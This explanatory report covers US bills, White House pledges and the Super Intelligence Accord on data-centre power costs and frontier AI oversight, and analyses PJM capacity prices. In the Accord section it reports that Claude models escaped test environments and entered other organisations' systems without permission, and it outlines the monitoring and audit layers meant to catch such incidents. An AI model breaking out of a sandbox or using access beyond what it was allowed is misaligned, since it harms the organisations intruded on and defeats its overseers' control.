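# Bills in Congress on data-centre costs, frontier AI oversight and job displacement, 2025 to 2026, and who sponsors them

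## How does a bill move through Congress, and what makes it binding?

By September 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) industry or help it grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Some bills concern electricity. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, need a lot of it, and members disagree about who should pay for the extra power plants and lines. Other bills would put the most capable AI models under federal oversight, and others deal with workers whose jobs AI takes over.

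News coverage of these bills often leaves out how far they have moved through Congress. A bill can make headlines on the day a member introduces it and never receive a vote. Coverage is also often vague about what a bill would require anyone to do if it passed, and the bills differ greatly in what they would require.

### Introduction and committee

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill. That member is the bill's sponsor, and members who add their names to it are cosponsors. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, explains the House rules in *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025). A House bill has one sponsor, the member whose name comes first, and there has been no limit on the number of cosponsors since 1979. Members can cosponsor a bill when it is introduced or later, until the committees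 considering it have finished with it. They can also withdraw their names.

Cosponsoring a bill is easy. A member's aide contacts the sponsor's office, and the sponsor sends a form to the clerk. Colleagues generally take cosponsorship as a sign of support, but it does not bind the member to vote for the bill. A bill is usually called bipartisan if it has only one name from each party, however many names it has in total. Representatives can cosponsor only House bills. To put the same text before the Senate, supporters need a senator to introduce a companion bill, which has its own number, sponsor and cosponsors.

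A bill cannot have cosponsors until someone introduces it. In September 2026, Senate Republican leader John Thune of South Dakota and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota were still working on an AI bill and had not released it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Once a bill is introduced, it is sent to committee, a step called referral. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how the two chambers do this differently. The Speaker of the House sends a bill to every committee with authority over some part of it, and each committee may work only on its own part. The Senate almost always sends a bill to the one committee whose subject dominates it.

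Most bills stall in committee, usually without a vote. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which ones get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses argue for and against the proposal, but a bill can advance without one. The most important step is the markup, a meeting at which committee members propose and vote on changes, then vote on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so scheduling one is evidence of support. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters in September 2026 that his committee was working on a possible AI markup, but according to Roll Call, he could not say whether the two parties would agree.

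Once a committee reports a bill, it goes on a calendar, which is only a list of bills the chamber may take up. Many bills stay on it until the Congress ends.

### The House floor and the Senate floor

In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills come to a vote. They bring up most of these bills under a fast-track procedure called suspension of the rules. It limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments, and requires two thirds of the members voting to pass a bill, which is 290 if all 435 take part. The other main route is a special rule, which the House adopts to set the terms of debate for one bill, and the bill then needs only a simple majority to pass.

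Leaders mostly use the fast track for bills they expect to pass easily, so large House majorities are fairly common and are weaker evidence of a bill's prospects than they look. Cosponsors also count directly under a narrow procedure. If a bill keeps at least 290 cosponsors for a total of 25 legislative days (roughly, days on which the House meets), its sponsor can ask to put it on the Consensus Calendar. For most of a Congress, the Speaker must bring up at least one bill from that calendar each week the House convenes.

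The Senate must agree to take up a bill before senators can debate or amend it, and the quick way to do this is by unanimous consent. A senator, usually the majority leader, asks the Senate to turn to the bill. If nobody objects, work begins at once, but a single objection defeats the request. Often a senator warns the leader in advance of an objection, and the leader never makes the request. This is known as placing a "hold" on the bill.

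The slower way for the Senate to take up a bill is a motion to proceed. The motion needs only a simple majority, but senators can debate it without limit, so opponents can prevent a vote by filibustering. The Congressional Research Service describes how the Senate can limit debate through a vote called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a petition, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If three fifths of all senators agree, normally 60 of the 100, the Senate can consider the question for no more than 30 further hours. It then votes on the question itself, which needs a simple majority. A contested bill may have to clear the 60-vote bar twice, once on the motion to take it up and once on the bill.

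A vote against cloture on the motion to proceed is a vote against starting debate on the bill. A senator may cast it because they object to the bill's content or the terms of debate, or because they want leverage over something else. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican-led bill on data-centre costs, passed the House 417 to 3 and then stalled in the Senate. All but four Democrats there opposed taking it up, but those votes alone do not show that they opposed its content.

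Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of those voting in each chamber. It seldom does, so members usually have to consider the president's position while writing the bill.

### Four degrees of force

Passage settles whether a text becomes law. How much the law then demands depends on the wording, and proposals on the same problem can differ enormously. Suppose the problem is who pays for the power lines that serve a data centre. There are four degrees of force, from weakest to strongest, each with an invented example:

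- A voluntary pledge is a public commitment that no law obliges a company to keep. *Example: a company announces that it will pay for the power lines to its new data centre.*
- A duty to consider makes state regulators examine a proposed standard and leaves them free to reject it. *Example: every state utility commission must hold a hearing on whether data centres should pay for their own lines.*
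- A reporting duty makes a company disclose information without making it change what it does. *Example: a company must publish each year what the lines to its data centre cost and who paid for them.*
- A conduct requirement makes a company do something or stop doing it, usually on pain of a penalty. *Example: a company must pay for the lines to its data centre or face a fine of $1 million a day.*

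The duty to consider a standard is legally binding, but it applies only to the state regulator. The company has no obligation unless the state then adopts the standard, so every state could hold a hearing without changing any customer's electricity bill.

A reporting duty is binding, but a company that discloses an embarrassing figure has fully complied. Disclosure can still have effects because customers, investors and legislators may act on what they learn, and a law can punish a false report even if the underlying conduct is legal. A conduct requirement with no penalty, or no agency to enforce it, may achieve less than a well-enforced reporting duty. Many bills contain provisions of differing force, so it makes more sense to classify each provision than the whole bill. The quickest way is to check the verb and who must act, since "shall pay", "shall report" and "shall consider" impose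 very different duties.

A "sense of Congress" resolution states an opinion of the two chambers, for instance that technology companies should cover their own costs. It never goes to the president and has no legal force. The same words in a bill remain a non-binding opinion even after the bill becomes law, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Federal agencies do watch such statements, since Congress may pass a binding rule if agencies ignore them.

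Oversight bills usually place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. They tend to define these models by the computation used in training, often with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). They use computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an official can check it, whereas capability is hard to measure and becomes clear only once the model exists.

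### Who controls Congress, and the January deadline

Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th began in January 2025 and ends in January 2027. Republicans have controlled both chambers throughout, having taken the Senate and held the House in the 2024 elections (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). Their 53 Senate seats were seven short of the 60 votes needed for cloture, which ends debate, so a bill that Democrats tried to block needed at least seven of their votes even if every Republican supported it.

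Democrats won both chambers of Congress from Republicans in the elections of 3 November 2026. PBS News reported the Senate result in *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026), and the Associated Press reported the House result in a story that MPR News published as *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026).

A recount in Minnesota brought the Democrats to 260 House seats against 173 on 3 December (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to run-offs on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026), so the Democrats will finish with between 260 and 262. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, including two held by independents who sit with them.

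The biggest immediate change for AI bills is that Democrats will chair every committee from January and decide which proposals get a markup. They will not be able to legislate alone. According to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, a united Democratic caucus still needs four Republican senators for cloture and, if every senator votes, 11 to override a veto by President Donald Trump. An override would also need about 30 House Republicans, based on the count of 3 December.

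Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson she suspects that a bill that changes enough to win the four Republicans it needs might win a dozen, because few senators sit near the ideological centre. If that is right, the AI bills that get through the next Senate are likely to clear 60 votes with some room to spare, and the rest may fall well short.

A bill can become law only during the Congress in which a member introduced it. It keeps its place in the process until that Congress finally adjourns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). The present members can therefore still pass bills in the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the arrival of their successors. Any bill they have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses.

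A bill that has cleared a committee but not both chambers by the end of a Congress is dead unless a member reintroduces it, as Senator Jeff Bingaman's office told constituents in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010). This is true even if the bill passed the House by a large margin. A reintroduced bill gets a new number and a new referral, and its sponsor has to collect cosponsors again, although some of the old ones will no longer be in Congress.

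### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduce a bill for federal testing of advanced AI.
- 5 November 2025: Senators Hawley and Mark Warner (Democrat) introduce a bill on reporting job losses due to AI.
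- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
- In the course of 2026: The House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act, which then stalls in the Senate.
- March 2026: Large technology companies sign a pledge at the White House on data-centre electricity costs.
- 14 September 2026: President Trump posts that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
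- 15 September 2026: House Speaker Mike Johnson says that AI companies can regulate themselves.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of both chambers.
- 3 December 2026: The Democratic total in the House reaches 260 seats.
- 12 December 2026: Louisiana holds run-offs for the last two House seats.

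## What have AI companies promised without a law?

In 2026, while Congress debated its bills, the White House obtained two sets of voluntary public promises from technology companies. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of 4 March covers who pays for data centres' electricity, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September covers the safety of frontier models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed both. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle signed only the electricity pledge, and Anthropic and Nvidia signed only the Accord.

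### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump announced the electricity pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Seven companies signed it at the White House eight days later: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to the federal environment agency, EPA (2026). In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they made five commitments:

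1. They will "build, bring, or buy" the new power their data centres need and pay its full cost. The power must come from new plants or from others that add to the supply.
2. They will pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment that their data centres require, including upgrades to the wider network.
3. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay for the power and equipment that utilities bring online for them even if they never use it.
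4. They will hire locally and set up training programmes.
5. They will coordinate with grid operators and, "whenever possible", lend their backup generators to the grid when power is short.

The promise to pay for unused power matters because data-centre plans change. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant for a data centre that closes three years later. Unless the data centre's owner keeps paying, the utility's other customers could have to cover much of the plant's cost.

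The wording gives companies a fair amount of leeway. The supply commitment covers "new energy demands", which excludes the electricity existing data centres already use, and it sets no date by which a new plant must be running. Companies also promise to negotiate separate rates, but those negotiations could fail.

Trump described the pledge more strongly than its text supports. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), he declared that the companies "guarantee" that data centres will not raise household electricity costs. The five commitments cover what companies will pay for, not what happens to household bills. A company could keep all five while its neighbours' bills rose because of storm repairs or higher gas prices, so the guarantee would be hard to test.

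On 23 July, Trump announced that many more organisations had joined the pledge. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* lists 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives (utilities that their customers own), 28 data-centre developers and 23 Republican governors. With the original seven companies, that makes 219. The White House's undated page *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* gives a total of more than 300 organisations, which together cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses.

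Those totals overstate how many separate companies signed, because the list includes trade associations and counts American Electric Power separately from AEP Ohio and AEP Texas, which it owns. The 80% figure measures how much electricity the signatories deliver, not how many data centres cover their own costs.

The expansion was partly a reply to The Wall Street Journal and other critics, who had doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge because state regulators and electricity buyers and sellers together determine power prices. The White House said it now had commitments from all of these groups. That is an overstatement, because the July count did not include 27 governors, and in most states a utility commission, not the governor, approves electricity rates.

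### Senate Concurrent Resolution 30

Three weeks after the White House signing, Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced a resolution praising the pledge. His only cosponsor was Roger Marshall of Kansas, a fellow Republican. As drafted, *S. Con. Res. 30* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would express the sense of Congress that the pledge "reflects sound national policy" and encourage other companies to adopt it voluntarily.

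The resolution went to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 25 March. It was still there in mid-2026, with no Democratic cosponsor, according to *Votes* (2026), a page from the legislation tracker LegiScan. Like any "sense of Congress" resolution, it would not make the pledge legally binding, but the Ratepayer Protection Act would write parts of the pledge into law.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

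"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House later listed Musk's company as SpaceX.

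The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
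- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The part about hacking followed real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in testing. If the four layers worked, the controls would detect such a break-in, the internal team and the auditor would already have tested that detection, and the board committee would make sure the company fixed the cause.

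The Accord had no deadlines at first. Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, were to lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published these dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

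| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

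These commitments are modest. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board meeting is only a goal, since the White House said companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

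The content of the standards matters more than the dates, because an auditor can confirm that a company meets its own standard even if that standard is too low. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the Accord lets AI companies decide how much oversight they get and what it covers (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

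### Who checks compliance, and what follows a breach?

Nobody is assigned to check compliance with the ratepayer pledge, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Trump's proclamation does not change either fact. One of its two operative clauses declares that the pledge carries out national policy, and the other records that seven companies have accepted it.

State regulators may check some of the same conduct. If a company writes its promises into a contract with a utility, the utility can enforce them. If a state commission approves a tariff (a published set of rates and terms), a data centre that takes power under it has to pay on those terms. The legal obligation comes from the contract or tariff and would be just as strong if the company had never signed the pledge.

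Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. In Mascellino's account of the text, companies have no duty to publish the reports or send them to the government, so an outsider might never learn that a company had failed an audit.

The Accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised its compliance might face a case. That case would be about the false advertising, so a company that broke its promise openly would probably have little to fear.

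The government has a separate voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, but has kept its terms confidential. In a letter of 9 September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release them. While the terms are secret, the public cannot tell whether companies are following them.

### Could a later president drop the pledges?

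A later president could drop both without asking Congress. A new proclamation can cancel an old one, and a president could disband the task force or stop holding meetings. The Accord creates no regulations to repeal. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks its entry for the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, as defunct.

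The companies' promises could outlast the administration that asked for them. A company could keep paying for its power plants and hiring auditors because it considers this good business or fears bad publicity. But it could also stop, and no court would make it continue based on the pledge alone.

### What evidence is there that companies are complying?

As of early December, none of the Accord's deadlines had arrived, so there was no evidence yet of whether companies were complying. By February, it should be clear whether each company has named an auditor and published its timetable. Judging the quality of the audits will take longer and will depend on someone publishing the results.

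The ratepayer pledge has been running for longer, and the administration points to deals in seven states. In the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), it lists these among others:

- In Indiana, customers of the utility NiSource should get back $1.4 billion or more over 15 years from its deals with Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet.
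- In Mississippi, Entergy's agreement with Amazon is worth roughly $2 billion to customers and covers the full cost of new transmission.
- In Louisiana, Meta pays all the costs of connecting its Richland Parish data centre.
- In Texas, the developer Crusoe is powering a 900-megawatt campus with its own gas generation and batteries.

These arrangements are real, and some are large, but they are weak evidence that the pledge is working. The White House gives no dates for the deals and does not show that the pledge caused any of them. Several of the savings are projections. The Louisiana item covers only the cost of connecting a data centre, while the companies also promised to pay for generation. The administration chose which deals to list, so readers could not use the list to identify a company that had failed to comply.

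Some of what the pledge promises would probably have happened anyway. According to Latitude Media, it largely resembles the special tariffs for very large customers that 25 utilities had already adopted or proposed. Latitude Media also reported that energy bills were still rising as utilities joined the pledge. Bills rise for many reasons, so this does not prove that a company broke its word. But Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts were already saying on signing day that the pledge would not shield households from the cost.

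### The case for pledges, and the reply

The best argument for pledges is speed. The ratepayer pledge had seven signatures eight days after it was mentioned in a speech, and about 200 more within five months. The Accord had dates nine weeks after the signing. Congress has been much slower, and even the resolution praising the ratepayer pledge was still in committee months after it was introduced.

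Pledges are also easier to change than laws. Under the Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which they can revise as models improve. A statute with a fixed computation threshold could be out of date within a year or two, and amending it would require passing a bill through the Senate again. A pledge doesn't need a new agency with its own staff and budget. Federal law leaves retail electricity rates largely to the states, but the White House can invite governors and utilities to sign the same pledge without first settling how far federal power extends.

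Companies have their own reasons to sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that wants that confidence has some incentive to keep its word, especially if journalists and investors are watching.

The counterargument is that this incentive is the only thing holding companies to their pledges. If a utility raises household rates to pay for a line to a signatory's data centre, a household cannot sue the company for breaking the pledge. It can object when the state commission reviews the rates, but it could already do that before the March 2026 pledge. A state is in much the same position and can act only under its own laws. If an AI model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital might be able to sue for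 the damage under ordinary law, but it could not sue over the developer's failure to hire an auditor.

Pledges can also put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage. A developer that pays for a new power plant has higher costs than a rival that never signed, or that signed and quietly did less. Companies that keep their pledges therefore have a reason to want a law that applies to everyone.

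The Accord's signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to write their commitments into laws or regulations, and some of the oversight bills in Congress would make outside audits mandatory. But on the day of the signing, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* took the Accord to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

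## How can a data centre raise other people's electricity bills?

American households mostly pay two kinds of charge for electricity. Supply charges cover the power they use, and delivery charges cover the lines and equipment that bring it to them. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, a guide from the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board, Sherman (2026) writes that data centres have pushed up both in the state. Sherman warns residents that blocking a data centre in their town will not protect them from higher bills. A utility spreads its delivery costs over its whole territory, and much of the supply price comes from auctions that cover many states.

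### Who sets the prices

State utility commissions approve the retail rates that most utilities charge homes and businesses. They also decide how much of the local grid's cost each group of customers pays. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and the wholesale markets, where power plants sell electricity to utilities and other retailers.

In much of the country, a grid operator runs the wholesale electricity market under FERC's supervision. The largest operator, PJM, serves over 67 million people in 13 states. One is Virginia, which has the world's biggest cluster of data centres, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority.

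Because of this split, neither level of government can fully protect households. A state commission can make a data centre pay for a new substation but cannot change the price in PJM's auctions. FERC can change the auction rules, but state commissions decide how a utility divides the resulting costs between households and factories.

### Incremental and shared costs

Cost allocation is the set of rules that divides a utility's costs among its groups of customers. A commission first decides how much the utility may collect in total. The commission then divides that sum, usually according to how much electricity each group uses, how much it draws at the busiest hours and how many customers it has.

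It can be hard to decide which costs belong to the data centre. An incremental cost is one the utility would not have had without the data centre, while a shared cost pays for equipment that many customers use. The cable from a substation to the data centre's fence is clearly incremental. A new high-voltage line 50 miles away can be both, because the utility may have built it for the data centre but nearby towns also benefit. The data centre's owner will want all customers to pay for that line, households will want the data centre to pay, and both have a reasonable case.

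### Shared grid upgrades

In an invented example, a utility spends $120 million strengthening its network for a data centre and recovers the money at $12 million a year. The data centre pays the ordinary rates for a large customer, which cover 40% of the upgrade, or $4.8 million a year. The utility's 500,000 households pay the other $7.2 million, or $14.40 each a year. If the commission instead charged the data centre for the whole upgrade, the households would pay nothing for it.

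### Customers who leave or never arrive

Utilities recover the cost of lines and power plants over decades, and a data centre may not stay that long. If the data centre in the example closes, the utility still has to collect $12 million a year, and each household's share rises to $24. Households would also pay $24 if the developer cancelled the project after the utility had finished the upgrade.

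A planned data centre may be cancelled. Developers sometimes propose the same one in several places, and local opposition has stopped some major projects. In 2025, PJM's staff suggested that utilities ask about duplicate proposals and that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, Utility Dive reported. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new customers, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). A contract requiring the data centre in the example to pay $12 million a year for 15 years would protect the households for that long, provided its owner stayed solvent.

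### Higher wholesale prices

A grid operator generally uses the cheapest power plants first and pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs. A data centre adds demand day and night, so the operator has to use more expensive plants, which raises the price for every buyer.

Suppose the invented data centre raises the wholesale price by $5 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, a fairly typical amount, pays $50 more a year if its utility passes on the full increase. No rule on upgrade costs would prevent this, because the household would owe the extra $50 even if the data centre paid the whole $120 million. A new power plant might prevent it, if the plant opened in time and in the right place. If the data centre left, the wholesale price would probably fall again, so the household is unlikely to pay both the $50 and the $24 for long.

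PJM also buys capacity, which means paying power plants to be available when demand peaks. It holds these auctions ahead of time, normally by three years, using a forecast of demand. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the results:

| Year of supply, starting in June | Price per megawatt per day |
| --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | $28.92 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 |
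| 2026–27 | $329.17 (with a price cap) |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 (with a price cap) |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 (with a price cap) |

At these prices, capacity for a household that draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest would cost about $32 in the first year and $360 in the third. According to Sherman, the 2026 supply prices of Illinois's two big utilities are 29% to 50% higher than two years earlier, largely because of capacity auctions.

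### How much of PJM's increase came from data centres?

The best-known estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in capacity charges from the July 2026 auction, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%. The monitor gets these numbers by recalculating the auction results without the data-centre demand and taking the difference. The American Public Power Association described a series of these sensitivity analyses for an earlier auction.

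A small increase in demand can greatly raise the total cost of capacity. If PJM needs slightly more capacity than it can easily get, the auction price rises, and every plant that sells in the auction earns the higher price, including plants that opened decades ago.

Much of this money is for data centres that do not exist yet. The previous auction, in December 2025, also came to $16.4 billion. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of that to data centres, including about $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If some of those never open, PJM's customers will have paid for capacity they did not need.

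The totals are not the same as increases in household bills. As PJM (2026) points out, the auction price does not affect the demand that some utilities cover with their own power plants or long-term contracts. The totals would have been higher without the price cap, which took $3.2 billion off one auction.

Even if data centres "caused" 46% of the charges, other causes could account for more than 54%, because causes can overlap. Prices rise when demand outgrows supply, so either less demand or more supply could have prevented the same increase. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes falling 6,517 megawatts short of its requirement to both the surge in data-centre demand and trouble in global supply chains. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM itself. They rebuilt its planning model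 and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, which could be true even if the monitor's estimate is also right. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its energy model to clients.

Capacity is only part of the wholesale cost. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost 50.3% more than a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). Capacity costs rose by 207.1%, energy costs by 47.7% and transmission costs by 5.6%. Energy is by far the largest component, so by these figures it accounted for about three fifths of the increase, and capacity for about a third.

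The monitor estimates that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale price, through the capacity market in the year to July, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more if its utility passed on the full amount. The estimate leaves out anything data centres added to energy and transmission costs.

### National studies that found no increase

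National studies up to 2024, however, link growth in electricity use to lower prices. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared price changes across states. Between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. This correlation does not prove that growth lowered prices, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap.

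Watten and colleagues tried to avoid that problem. They needed something that attracts data centres to a state but doesn't otherwise affect its electricity prices, and they chose the length of interstate highways the government planned there in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centres need them. After controlling for population and economic output, they estimated that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimated effect was about half as large.

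This is because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. To use invented numbers again, a utility that spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours has to charge an average of $100 for each one. If a data centre then buys another million megawatt-hours and adds $50 million to the utility's costs, the average falls to about $95. If the data centre leaves and the extra costs remain, the average rises to $105.

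I would put more weight on the absence of an increase than on the size of the fall.

The highway measure is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went over the full period. Simpler regressions and a test of year-to-year changes both gave effects close to zero. Watten and colleagues also write that data centres cut the average customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but they base that figure on their estimate for the full period. Their estimate for those years alone implies a cut of less than 3%. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electric utilities largely fund.

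### A projection for Texas

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if developers built all 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, a total of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $82 for a household that uses 5 megawatt-hours in those months. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents of the increase and transmission charges for the other 0.52.

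In the model's main case, data centres already pay about $0.82 billion of the $2.72 billion annual cost of new transmission. If they were left out when this cost is divided, the increase for households would be 1.87 cents. If they paid all of it, households would still pay 1.12 cents more because of wholesale prices. Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centres would reduce the total increase to 0.92 cents, which saves households more than any change in who pays for the lines could.

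These results come from a model, and many announced projects may never open. The model also leaves out winter and assumes grid planners know future demand and weather perfectly.

### Why the findings differ

Both national studies stop in 2024, before PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025, so they could not have detected its effect on bills.

Spreading fixed costs over more electricity lowers the average cost only while the extra power costs less to supply than the current average. Watten and colleagues warn that this may no longer be the case, because gas turbines have long waiting lists, transformers are scarce and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. A data centre can help pay for equipment that would otherwise sit idle if the grid has spare capacity, but it bids against other customers when power is short.

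Regions also set prices differently. Where a utility owns its power plants and a state commission sets rates based on the plants' costs, a shortage does not automatically raise the price of power from existing plants. Households whose utilities buy power at auction are more exposed. Virginia has the most data centres of any state, and its biggest utility owns many of the plants it uses. Virginia's residential electricity prices rose by close to the national average up to 2024.

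The effect of new demand depends on where it is added, even within one state. Zhou and colleagues modelled adding 5 gigawatts of demand to different parts of the Texas grid without building anything new. When they added it near Houston, the grid failed to supply 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the season. When they added it near Childress, in the north-west, the shortfall was more than 500 times as large.

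The researchers also measured different things. The monitor estimates what data centres add to capacity charges, without subtracting what they pay towards the grid's fixed costs. Watten and colleagues estimate the net effect on retail prices by comparing states, so they would largely miss a cost that all of PJM's states share. They checked for effects on neighbouring states, but the highway measure worked very poorly in that test.

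Whether data centres have raised other people's bills is unsettled. New Jersey buys capacity in PJM's auctions, but *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026), which reports on a year of research at Rutgers University, concludes that data centres are "mostly not yet" raising bills there.

### Taking data centres out of the auction

Bowring told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules, technology companies cannot keep their White House pledge to protect consumers. A company can pay for its own power lines, but PJM still counts the company's demand in the auction that sets everyone's capacity price.

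Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026), data centres would bring their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. PJM would run its main auction without them, so other customers would no longer pay for capacity that data centres might never use.

Under a plan PJM filed with FERC in August 2026, new customers of 50 megawatts or more that do not bring their own capacity would lose power first in a shortage, starting in June 2027, and PJM would leave their demand out of the auction. Data centres could receive compensation for those cuts, and states would decide which customers pay, according to Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*.

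FERC has already objected to how PJM divides costs in another plan, to buy extra backstop power. In September, FERC approved only part of that plan, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In November, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

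## What would the data-centre cost bills make companies pay?

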